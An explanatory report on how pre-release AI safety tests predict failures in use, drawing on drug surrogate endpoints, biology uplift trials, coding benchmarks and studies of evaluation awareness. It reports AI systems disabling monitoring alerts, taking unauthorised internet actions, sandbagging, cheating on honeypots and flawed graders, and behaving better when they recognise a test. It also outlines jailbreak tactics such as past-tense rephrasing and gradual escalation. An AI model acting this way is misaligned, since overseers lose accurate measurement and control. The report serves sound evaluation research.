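# How well pre-release tests of AI systems predict failures in use, and whether later fixes hold

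## What the tests stand in for, and what counts as a fix

Pre-release safety testing means giving an AI model prepared questions, tasks and staged situations before customers get access to it, to try to predict how it will behave in use. These models are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell them as chatbots and, increasingly, as agents, which can run code, browse the web and work through long tasks with little supervision. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies and governments rely partly on these tests when they decide whether to release a model.

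Testers usually can't test directly for the outcome people care about, a harmful act in real use. Some acts are too dangerous to try. Checking a model for certain weapons-related abilities, for example, may mean prompting it to do part of the weapons work. Other acts are too rare, slow or expensive to wait for. Ordinary use is also too varied to test in full. In a December 2026 statement quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, OpenAI said it wants to know how its models behave "across far more situations than we can ever test". So testers test something else and use the results to draw conclusions about harmful acts in real use.

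### Surrogates and simulations

A surrogate task is one that testers use when the real task is too dangerous, slow, expensive or rare to test directly. A driving examiner, for example, asks for an emergency stop on a quiet road because staging a real emergency would be dangerous. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers ask it exam questions about virology and laboratory technique, and treat a high score as a warning. But a surrogate may not measure what it is supposed to. Bengio and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions often let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates the score.

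Simulated conditions are a constructed setting (invented documents, imitation tools, a closed network) meant to resemble real use. Testers of AI agents replace live systems with imitations so that an agent that wrongly deletes files does no real damage, much as pilots rehearse engine fires in a flight simulator. In one study, OpenAI used a second language model to simulate the replies of real software tools.

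A test can use either device without the other. An agent might fix a genuine software bug in a sealed copy of the code, or tackle an artificial puzzle with a live internet connection, in which case the test can do actual damage. The definition of a field failure therefore covers harmful or unintended behaviour that occurs once a system is in real use *or touches real systems*. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported on a UK safety evaluation in which the agents being tested took unauthorised actions on the real internet. Anthropic has had incidents of its own, and Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company temporarily stopped running many of the tests that give models internet access.

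Predictive validity is how closely a test result forecasts the outcome in use that it is meant to stand for. A university entrance exam has predictive validity to the extent that high scorers go on to get better degrees, which the university can check. AI developers can run a similar check by recording a forecast before release and counting how often the behaviour occurs afterwards, as OpenAI did for 20 kinds of bad behaviour in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A forecast can be right that a new model will mislead users more often than the old one but far off on the rate, which a developer needs to decide whether the fault is tolerable. Predictive validity is also specific to an outcome, so a coding exam might predict very well how useful an agent will be to programmers but not whether it will delete their backups.

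Most release decisions have to be made before that kind of count is available. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes an earlier check. A regulator uses the developer's own test results to build a second set of tests on the same kind of task, with more varied inputs. The regulator describes these tests to the developer, who isn't allowed to run them, and asks for a forecast of whether the model will succeed on each one. Someone then runs the tests and scores the forecasts. A developer who does little better than chance does not understand how the model's behaviour carries over from one setting to another, and probably can't say much about real use either.

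That inference is much stronger when forecasts are poor than when they are accurate. Accurate forecasts would show that results carry over from one set of tests to another, but not that they carry over to use. Chan is unsure the exercise is worth the effort, because a developer might learn more by running the wider tests, and it may turn out that nobody can forecast such results well.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

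Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for building a weapon. Tendency tests, also called propensity tests, measure what it is inclined to do, such as favouring men when it rates job applications. Chan uses these two examples to draw the distinction, which matters because the two kinds of test go wrong in different ways.

A single success shows that a model has a capability, but repeated failures don't show that it lacks one, since a better prompt might have succeeded. After OpenAI released GPT-3, researchers discovered that asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step raised its scores on numerous tasks, so earlier tests had understated what the model could do. Tests can also understate capability because of sandbagging, where a model performs worse in an evaluation than it does elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments that have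 produced sandbagging.

When a test measures tendency, a single bad answer shows only that the behaviour is possible. The tester also needs to know how often it happens under the conditions users create, which requires a sample that looks like real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three sources of evidence: fixed sets of test tasks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which AI agents deliberately search for misbehaviour. Adversarial auditing is good at showing that a fault exists, but what it finds depends on the access and computing power the agents get. RBC-Ukraine reports that the results also don't show how common the fault is in practice.

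### Three ways a test misleads

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to an official view on these questions. It grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk".

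Tests tend to overstate how useful AI systems are, and they also miss some risks, which is a separate problem. In one study that the review cites, an agent wrote working code that still needed a lot of human effort before a real project could use it. In another, language models tuned to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. These examples show that there is a gap between test results and performance in use, but they come from very different settings and don't measure how large it is. According to the review, the problem has also got worse because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

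OpenAI sorts the causes into three, and the sorting is useful because each needs a different remedy.

A test may cover too few situations, and some of the missing ones are very hard to foresee. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) recounts a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat program. The agent took the order to include the security alerts that monitored it, and switched them off. Other gaps are more ordinary. For example, researchers have got round a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A test that stops after one message will also miss failures that come later in a conversation. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that people extract harmful information by gradual escalation, so a model that copes with the first message may fail by the fifth.

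A test may also contain the right situations in the wrong proportions. People usually build a test with a particular misbehaviour in mind and draw on situations where it has appeared before. Similarly, customs officers choose which suitcases to search, so the share of searched suitcases that contain contraband is a poor estimate of the share among all suitcases. Searching more suitcases on the same hunches doesn't improve the estimate. This kind of selection invalidates the rate measured by a tendency test, but it does no harm if the aim is only to find out whether the fault can occur at all.

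Finally, the model may detect that it is being tested, from clues such as slightly inconsistent tool replies, made-up data, and obstacles that look planted. The main worry is that it will then behave better in the test than in real use, but it can also behave worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in the test than in comparable real use.

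Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Adversarial prompts cover more rare and severe failures, but they misrepresent how often those failures occur in use, and they are often easy to recognize as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) replays real conversations with the new model. This gives realistic proportions and few clues that the conversation is a test, but it will mostly miss failures too rare to appear in the sample.

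### The kinds of fix

In July 2026 OpenAI described a failure in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During a limited, monitored trial by staff, the model began to show unwanted behaviour that "our existing deployment evaluations had not captured", according to OpenAI's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *openai shares some alignment problems*. OpenAI suggests a possible reason, which is that the persistence that makes such a model useful also gives it more chances to do something unwanted, in ways that tests for shorter tasks may miss.

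A fix is any change that a developer makes after a failure to stop it recurring. There are five main kinds.

- Rollback: the developer withdraws the faulty version and goes back to an earlier one, which removes the fault along with everything else that was new.
- Changed instructions: the developer rewrites the standing text that the model receives before every conversation (the system prompt) and leaves the model itself alone.
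- Safety classifier: a separate, usually smaller model screens requests and answers and blocks the ones it scores as harmful, though the main model may remain perfectly able to produce them.
- Retraining: the developer trains the model further, for instance on examples of the failure paired with better responses, and so alters the internal numbers that generate its behaviour.
- Tighter permissions and isolation: the developer restricts who may use the model and what it can reach, or confines it to a closed environment (a sandbox), so that the same behaviour does less damage.

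Each of these fixes has drawbacks, and none is completely reliable. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse but vulnerable to some attacks. They rate training a model to resist manipulation similarly. A sandbox limits the harm an agent can do, but the same restrictions also limit its useful work.

Developers therefore tend to combine several fixes. After the failures of its long-running model, OpenAI paused access and trained the model to take fewer unauthorised actions in pursuit of a user's goal. It also added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more visibility and control before it restored limited access. This is sensible engineering, but if the failures stop, it is hard to tell which change stopped them or which one the company could safely drop.

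### When a fix holds

A fix holds only if the reported failure stops, close variants of it stop, nothing else gets worse, and the effect persists in later versions of the system. A developer can have good evidence for one of these conditions and none for another.

Checking whether a reported failure has been fixed is often easy, but a language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a bad answer one day and a good one the next. If a failure shows up in one run out of a hundred, ten runs in a row will be clean about 90% of the time even without a fix.

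Variants are harder, because the list of them has no natural end. A model that now refuses a request in English may accept it in a language that was scarce in its training data, or when it is split into pieces that each look harmless. If a developer writes a test from the incident and trains the model until it passes, the pass mostly shows that the model can learn that test. Better evidence comes from real use, or from a held-out test, whose items played no part in making the fix. OpenAI says that better results on its incident-based tests did lead to safer behaviour in use, which is the right sort of evidence, though it is the company's own account.

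"Nothing else gets worse" is the condition a narrow test is least likely to check. If a model has given dangerous answers to people in a suicidal crisis, training it to refuse every question on the subject removes the reported failure and every variant anyone can think of. The model then scores perfectly on a refusal test, but it is useless to someone who needs to hear where to find help. Ryan reports that Anthropic considers declining to engage with a user in crisis a failure in itself. Anthropic advises measuring how often a model goes along with harmful requests together with how often it turns away harmless ones. "Unlearning", a kind of retraining that tries to suppress one dangerous area of knowledge, can also have unintended effects on a model's other abilities, according to Bengio and colleagues.

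A fix does not automatically carry over to the next version of a model. The new model may come out of fresh training that did not include the old correction, and a filter that suited the old model's phrasing may miss the new one's. OpenAI reuses the same tests partly to compare generations and catch regressions, meaning faults that come back. However, newer models are better at detecting tests, and Infobae reports that OpenAI has warned that a setting realistic enough for one generation can look artificial to the next. If a later model passes the old test, the fault may be gone, or the model may have detected that it was being tested.

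## How far success on a surrogate task carries over to the real task

Drug researchers have relied on surrogates for decades, for much the same reasons as AI testers. A trial that counts deaths can need thousands of patients and several years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measure that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, and take an improvement in it as a sign that patients will live longer. This inference is sometimes wrong, and in at least one well-known case the mistake killed people.

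### What makes a surrogate valid

People who have had a heart attack often develop extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers. Patients with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats. According to Wiki Journal Club, the studies of the time were too small to show whether giving the drugs saved lives, though it seemed an obvious way to do so.

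The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in 1987 to find out. According to the registry entry that Veeva reproduces, doctors first gave patients the drugs openly, and only those who responded went on to the randomised comparison with a placebo. So the drugs had already improved the surrogate in everyone who was randomised.

In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. In the final count reported by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Deaths and cardiac arrests from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, occurred in 5.7% of patients on the drugs and 2.2% of those on placebo. The investigators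 continued testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped it because of excess deaths too.

Also in 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to be like for this not to happen. His definition is that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, gives the conditions in symbols. Let $T$ be the true outcome (here, death), $S$ the surrogate and $Z$ the treatment a patient receives, and let $\lambda_T(t)$ be the risk of dying at time $t$ among patients who are still alive. The main condition is

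$$\lambda_T(t \mid S(t), Z) = \lambda_T(t \mid S(t)).$$

In words, once you know how a patient's surrogate has behaved up to time $t$, knowing which treatment the patient got tells you nothing more about the risk of death. Everything the treatment does to survival has to show up in the surrogate. The surrogate also has to predict death in the first place, so

$$\lambda_T(t \mid S(t)) \neq \lambda_T(t),$$

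and any effect that the treatment has on the surrogate must change the average risk of death.

In CAST, extra heartbeats predicted death and the drugs reduced them, yet patients on the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on placebo. The drugs must also have affected survival in some other way, which counting extra beats didn't detect. Even a strong correlation between a surrogate and an outcome can't rule this out.

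Prentice's condition requires the surrogate to account for the whole of the treatment's effect, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls a "probably unrealistic standard". Checking the condition also requires data on the true outcome, and researchers usually want a surrogate because they don't have those data. Because the condition includes the treatment, $Z$, a surrogate that passes for one drug may fail for another that works differently.

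In AI, the closest counterpart to a drug is a fix, such as retraining a model until it fails a safety test half as often as before. Then $S$ is the failure rate on the test, $T$ is the failure rate in use, and $Z$ is whether the model has been retrained. Prentice's condition requires that two models with the same failure rate on the test also have the same failure rate in use, even if only one of them was retrained. That won't hold if the retraining mostly taught the model the wording of the test, or taught it to recognise when it is being tested.

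The same scheme applies to dangerous knowledge, where $Z$ is whether a person has access to an AI model, $S$ is their score on an exam, and $T$ is whether they can do the laboratory work. Researchers have measured both $S$ and $T$, but not in the same people.

### Exams and laboratory benches

Most tests of laboratory knowledge are exams. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based tests in fairly typical formats. Some questions have one right answer in a list. Others are "multi-select", meaning several options may be right, so a lucky guess is less likely. One set requires short written responses, and two are agentic, with longer tasks to carry out on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tests over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program did the coding and agentic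 tests.

Across these tests, novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9).

The most influential of the eight sets is probably the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, and that novices with AI scored 28%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. So even on a written test, novices using AI did much worse than the models did alone.

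*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use language models. The researchers then randomly gave 77 of them internet access plus the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had internet access only. Both groups worked in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

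The participants had five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were to learn to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein, and measure RNA. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completion of the three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

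Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), and so did five people without it (6.6%).

### What the null result rules out

Nine completions are too few to show that AI is no help to a novice. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people finishing, their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

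The result is more informative in absolute terms. A rough calculation from the same counts gives an upper limit of about 7 percentage points on the benefit. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger benefit that a future trial might find. A benefit of that size is very unlikely for these novices and these models.

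Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have strong records at predicting events, to predict the result beforehand (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% completion without AI and 27% with it. If 27% had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, not four. But the forecasts implied that AI would multiply the completion rate by 2.25, which is inside the interval. So the forecasters were clearly too optimistic about how many novices would finish, but may or may not have been wrong about how much AI multiplies their chances.

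Some results suggest a smaller benefit. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, which was a significant difference. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

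Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all with such a task. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves somewhat less weight. It suggests that the benefit in the laboratory is much smaller than the fourfold gain on computer-based tests, though the two figures come from different people, tasks and scoring rules.

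### Why the exams and the laboratory disagree

An obvious explanation is that laboratory work needs manual skill and visual judgement, which a chatbot can't supply through text. Consistent with this, both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

But this is only part of the explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (The paper is a joint project of the think tank RAND and SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the Virology Capabilities Test.) The researchers looked at a step in the DNA assembly task that needs no manual skill. Before starting bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them.

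In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones. But many of them had requested wrong pieces as well. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more had the right pieces but used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did. So the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%, compared with the 21% or so that the original coding implies. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how the other 31 would have done with the right pieces.

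If this is right, the exams, besides leaving out manual skill, overstated how good the models' advice to novices would be on a problem that only requires reading sequences. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the exam questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter, and is also less able to notice a wrong answer. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, which is evidence against the idea that they just needed to use them more.

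Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poor prompts better, so the trial may understate what a novice could do with AI today. But this is another computer-based result, and no wet-lab trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by November 2026. Hong and colleagues say earlier hands-on studies were rare and either very small (ten people or fewer) or short.

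Newer computer-based tests are designed to resemble laboratory work more closely. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, including failed experiments and ambiguous images, whereas older tests use tidy charts chosen for scientific papers. This should make the test a better surrogate, but it would take another trial to find out whether the results predict anything about a novice at a bench.

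Such trials are slow but not especially expensive. This one cost $1.9 million, according to METR, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. The difficulty is the time they take. The companies launched four new frontier models during this one, and a company typically has only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR's post therefore proposes running a trial perhaps twice a year to check the quick tests that companies can repeat for every model. In Prentice's terms, this would mean measuring $T$ often enough to learn whether $S$ still tracks it.

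### Code that passes and code that people accept

In software, comparing the surrogate task with the real task is much easier. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A model writes a change, and an automatic grader runs tests to check whether it fixes the problem. In real projects, though, a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the code) reads the change and decides whether to accept it.

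METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 changes written by AI models and 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted. The maintainers were not told whether a human or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, which suggests that maintainers often disagree with earlier decisions about the same code and that it would be unfair to expect a model to reach 100%. METR therefore divided each approval rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers approved 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

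After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests. The automatic scores also seemed to be rising faster than the maintainers' approval, by about 10 points a year, but the evidence for this is much weaker when only models that were the best available at release are included. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

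METR concludes only that a model that scores 60% on the benchmark shouldn't be expected to solve 60% of a project's problems to its maintainers' satisfaction. It doesn't claim that models can't write acceptable code, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again.

An earlier experiment looked at a different outcome, which is whether AI saves skilled people time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks that they really wanted to do, and the equivalent of a coin flip decided for each task whether they could use AI. The measure was

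$$\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1,$$

so a negative number means that AI saved time.

Before the study, the developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of nearly 40%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers still believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster. The optimism is understandable, because the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

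This result is too old to be cited as a fact about current tools. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The estimated change in task time with AI was −18% for the returning developers, with an interval from −38% to +9%, and −4% for the new ones, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment therefore lost the tasks where developers expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation further.

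METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how much more value they create with AI. The survey avoids the recruitment problem, but it relies on people's own estimates, and the developers in the first experiment misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

### Which way a surrogate errs

A surrogate overstates ability when the real task needs skills that the surrogate leaves out. In the maintainers' study, for example, the automatic grader runs the code but doesn't assess how it is written. Many of the rejected changes solved the problem but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Worse, some broke other parts of the project, or didn't fix the problem despite passing the tests.

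A surrogate understates ability when testers give the model weaker tools, or put in less effort, than users eventually will. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments to make a protein more cheaply, using a robotic laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six rounds, the cost fell to $422 a gram, while the previous record was $698. The biggest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer and tools for analysing data. A judgment based on the earlier rounds would probably have underrated the model, but it is unclear by how much, because the team switched to better laboratory materials at the same time.

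Marking can also be too harsh. OpenAI has criticised coding benchmarks for "overly strict" tests, which can fail a different but correct solution because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. METR checked 27 SWE-bench problems for this flaw and found it in only one, but the sample is small. In principle, the same benchmark can be too lenient about quality and too strict about method, and readers can't tell from the final score which error is larger.

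How much a surrogate task's error matters depends on the decision it informs. If a developer wants to show that a model is too weak to help someone make a weapon, understating the model's ability is the dangerous error. Overstating it leads the company to add safeguards it didn't need, which cost money and make the model less convenient to use. For years companies could argue that their models were safe to release because they did worse than experts on biology exams. That argument was fairly cautious, since the exams probably overstate what a novice can do with AI. It no longer works because models now outscore the experts, and a high score on a test that overstates ability doesn't show that the danger is real. If a company wants to show that an agent is reliable enough to work on a hospital's software, overstating its ability is the dangerous error.

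Even a randomised trial with real cells and real DNA is a surrogate for a real attack, and its estimate of how much AI helps can be too high or too low. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, so the trial skipped obstacles that a real attacker would face. But the participants could work only during the sessions, couldn't ask another person for help, and were often not very good at using AI. Of those who had it, 40% never uploaded a picture of an experiment. A determined person with more time might do much better, and so might someone using software that other companies build around a model in the months after its release. According to METR's post, nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

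## How results change when a model recognises a test

A test of a language model may set exactly the right task and still mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently as a result. Blood pressure readings can mislead in a similar way. They are often higher in a doctor's surgery than at home because being measured makes some people nervous, so an accurate reading there is a poor guide to their blood pressure during the rest of the day.

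Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. The term doesn't imply that the model is conscious. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour. Only a change in behaviour makes the test result wrong, but most published figures are about recognition because it is easier to measure.

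### Three measures of recognition

Williams and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025. They compared ordinary ChatGPT conversations with six sets of conventional tests. Two sets were alignment tests, which check whether a model misbehaves, for example by deceiving its developer or cheating on an impossible coding task. The other four measured ability in mathematics, coding and answering hard questions.

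For the detection measure, a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 labelled each finished transcript as a test or as real use. For stated awareness, a monitoring model checked whether the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, explicitly mentioned an alignment test. Another monitor checked the chain of thought for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

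| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript labelled as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Stated awareness (alignment tests only) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The detection figures are less worrying than they look. Williams and colleagues read the detector's reasoning and found that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from people who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

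Detection studies measure what a model can recognise when asked, and the question itself may be a clue. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an earlier study in which Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, and human reviewers scored 0.996. On plain chat, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and the humans scored 0.81. All the models guessed "test" too often, and some treated the researchers' question as evidence that they were being tested.

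Metagaming is broader than stated awareness. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) defines it as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. In one test, a model is told not to use code and reasons that it had better obey because someone might inspect what it runs. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model hasn't decided whether it is in a test, or is wrong about what the graders want. This breadth helps explain why metagaming appeared in 62–76% of GPT-5.2's alignment-test transcripts, far more than stated awareness did.

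OpenAI traced the habit back through the training of o3, one of its earlier reasoning models. During a stage that rewarded the model for succeeding at difficult tasks, its stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests, although this stage included no alignment tasks and came before any safety training. Metagaming also rose in scenarios where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase. OpenAI's explanation is that thinking about the grader helps the model get high scores. If so, developers may keep producing this habit unintentionally.

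### How recognition distorts a rate

Let $p$ be the share of cases in which a model recognises a test (or mistakes real use for one). Let $a$ be how often it misbehaves in those cases, and $b$ how often it misbehaves in all the others. The overall rate of misbehaviour is then

$$m = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

Take some invented numbers. A model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it thinks it is in a test and in 2% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the test cases, the test reports

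$$0.8 \times 0.1\% + 0.2 \times 2\% = 0.48\%.$$

If it wrongly suspects a test in 5% of real conversations, the rate in use is

$$0.05 \times 0.1\% + 0.95 \times 2\% \approx 1.9\%.$$

The model misbehaves about four times as often in use as in the test, where the rate is 0.48%. Running more test cases would make that figure more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate in use. If the model recognised 99% of the test cases, the measured rate would be about 0.12%, a sixteenth of the rate in use.

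The gap between use and test can also be written as

$$m_{\text{use}} - m_{\text{test}} = (p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{use}})(b - a).$$

The measures of recognition cover the first bracket. The second bracket, $b - a$, is the effect of recognition on behaviour. If that effect is zero, the test result is right even when the model recognises every case. If a model behaves worse when it recognises a test, $b - a$ is negative and the test overstates the problem.

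The difference in behaviour between transcripts in which a model mentions a test and those in which it doesn't may not equal $b - a$, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For instance, a clumsy scenario might be both easier to recognise and less tempting. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which stated awareness often went with safer behaviour across models. That is consistent with recognition causing the safer behaviour, but doesn't show it. To show it, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

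### Experiments that change the belief

The simplest way to study the effect of test recognition is to tell the model that it is in a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 with a honeypot, a scenario that gives a model an apparent chance to misbehave, here by cheating on a task. Adding one line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark for agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%.

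The effect is large, but peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added line was also much more blatant than any clue a normal test would contain, and a model might treat it as a hint about what the user wants. But the 34% may understate how often the model cheats when it suspects nothing, because it may have recognised some of the honeypots without being told.

On peralice's wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, while the next most honest model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. peralice at first thought that Anthropic might have solved the problem, but Fable 5.2 then cheated on an ordinary coding task that wasn't designed as a trap but had a flawed, exploitable grader. peralice provisionally thinks that the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 is just much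 better at avoiding cheating on honeypots. If that is right, a developer who relied on the honeypot scores would expect an improvement that users wouldn't see.

Researchers can also edit the model's chain of thought, adding or deleting sentences in which it recognises a test, and then let it continue. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites two experiments of this kind with conflicting results. In a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues, the edits changed how often models took covert actions. In a 2026 experiment by Knecht and colleagues, they had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The models and tests differed, so both results could be right. Deleting a sentence may also remove the mention of the test without removing the model's recognition of it.

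A more direct approach is to interfere with the model's internal activity. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model showed signs of recognising a test about 13% of the time, for example by telling an automated auditor that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers found that patterns of activity corresponding to concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

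Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more prominent in its reasoning, and doesn't think the model was trying to fool anyone. But the motive hardly matters for predicting behaviour in use, and Anthropic accepts that it can't rule out evaluation awareness as a partial cause of the model's low rates of deception. Suppressing a concept like suspicion could also affect behaviour in other ways, which is a weakness of the experiment. A model that is less suspicious of everything might be easier to talk into misconduct even if it had never thought about tests.

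Researchers can check the method on a model whose response to tests is already known. In a 2026 experiment, reported in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, researchers trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during tests but not in real use. Pushing the model's internal activity towards "real use" reduced the habit. This kind of intervention can therefore reveal how a model behaves when it isn't treating the situation as a test, at least for a harmless, deliberately trained habit.

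### What the model thinks the test is for

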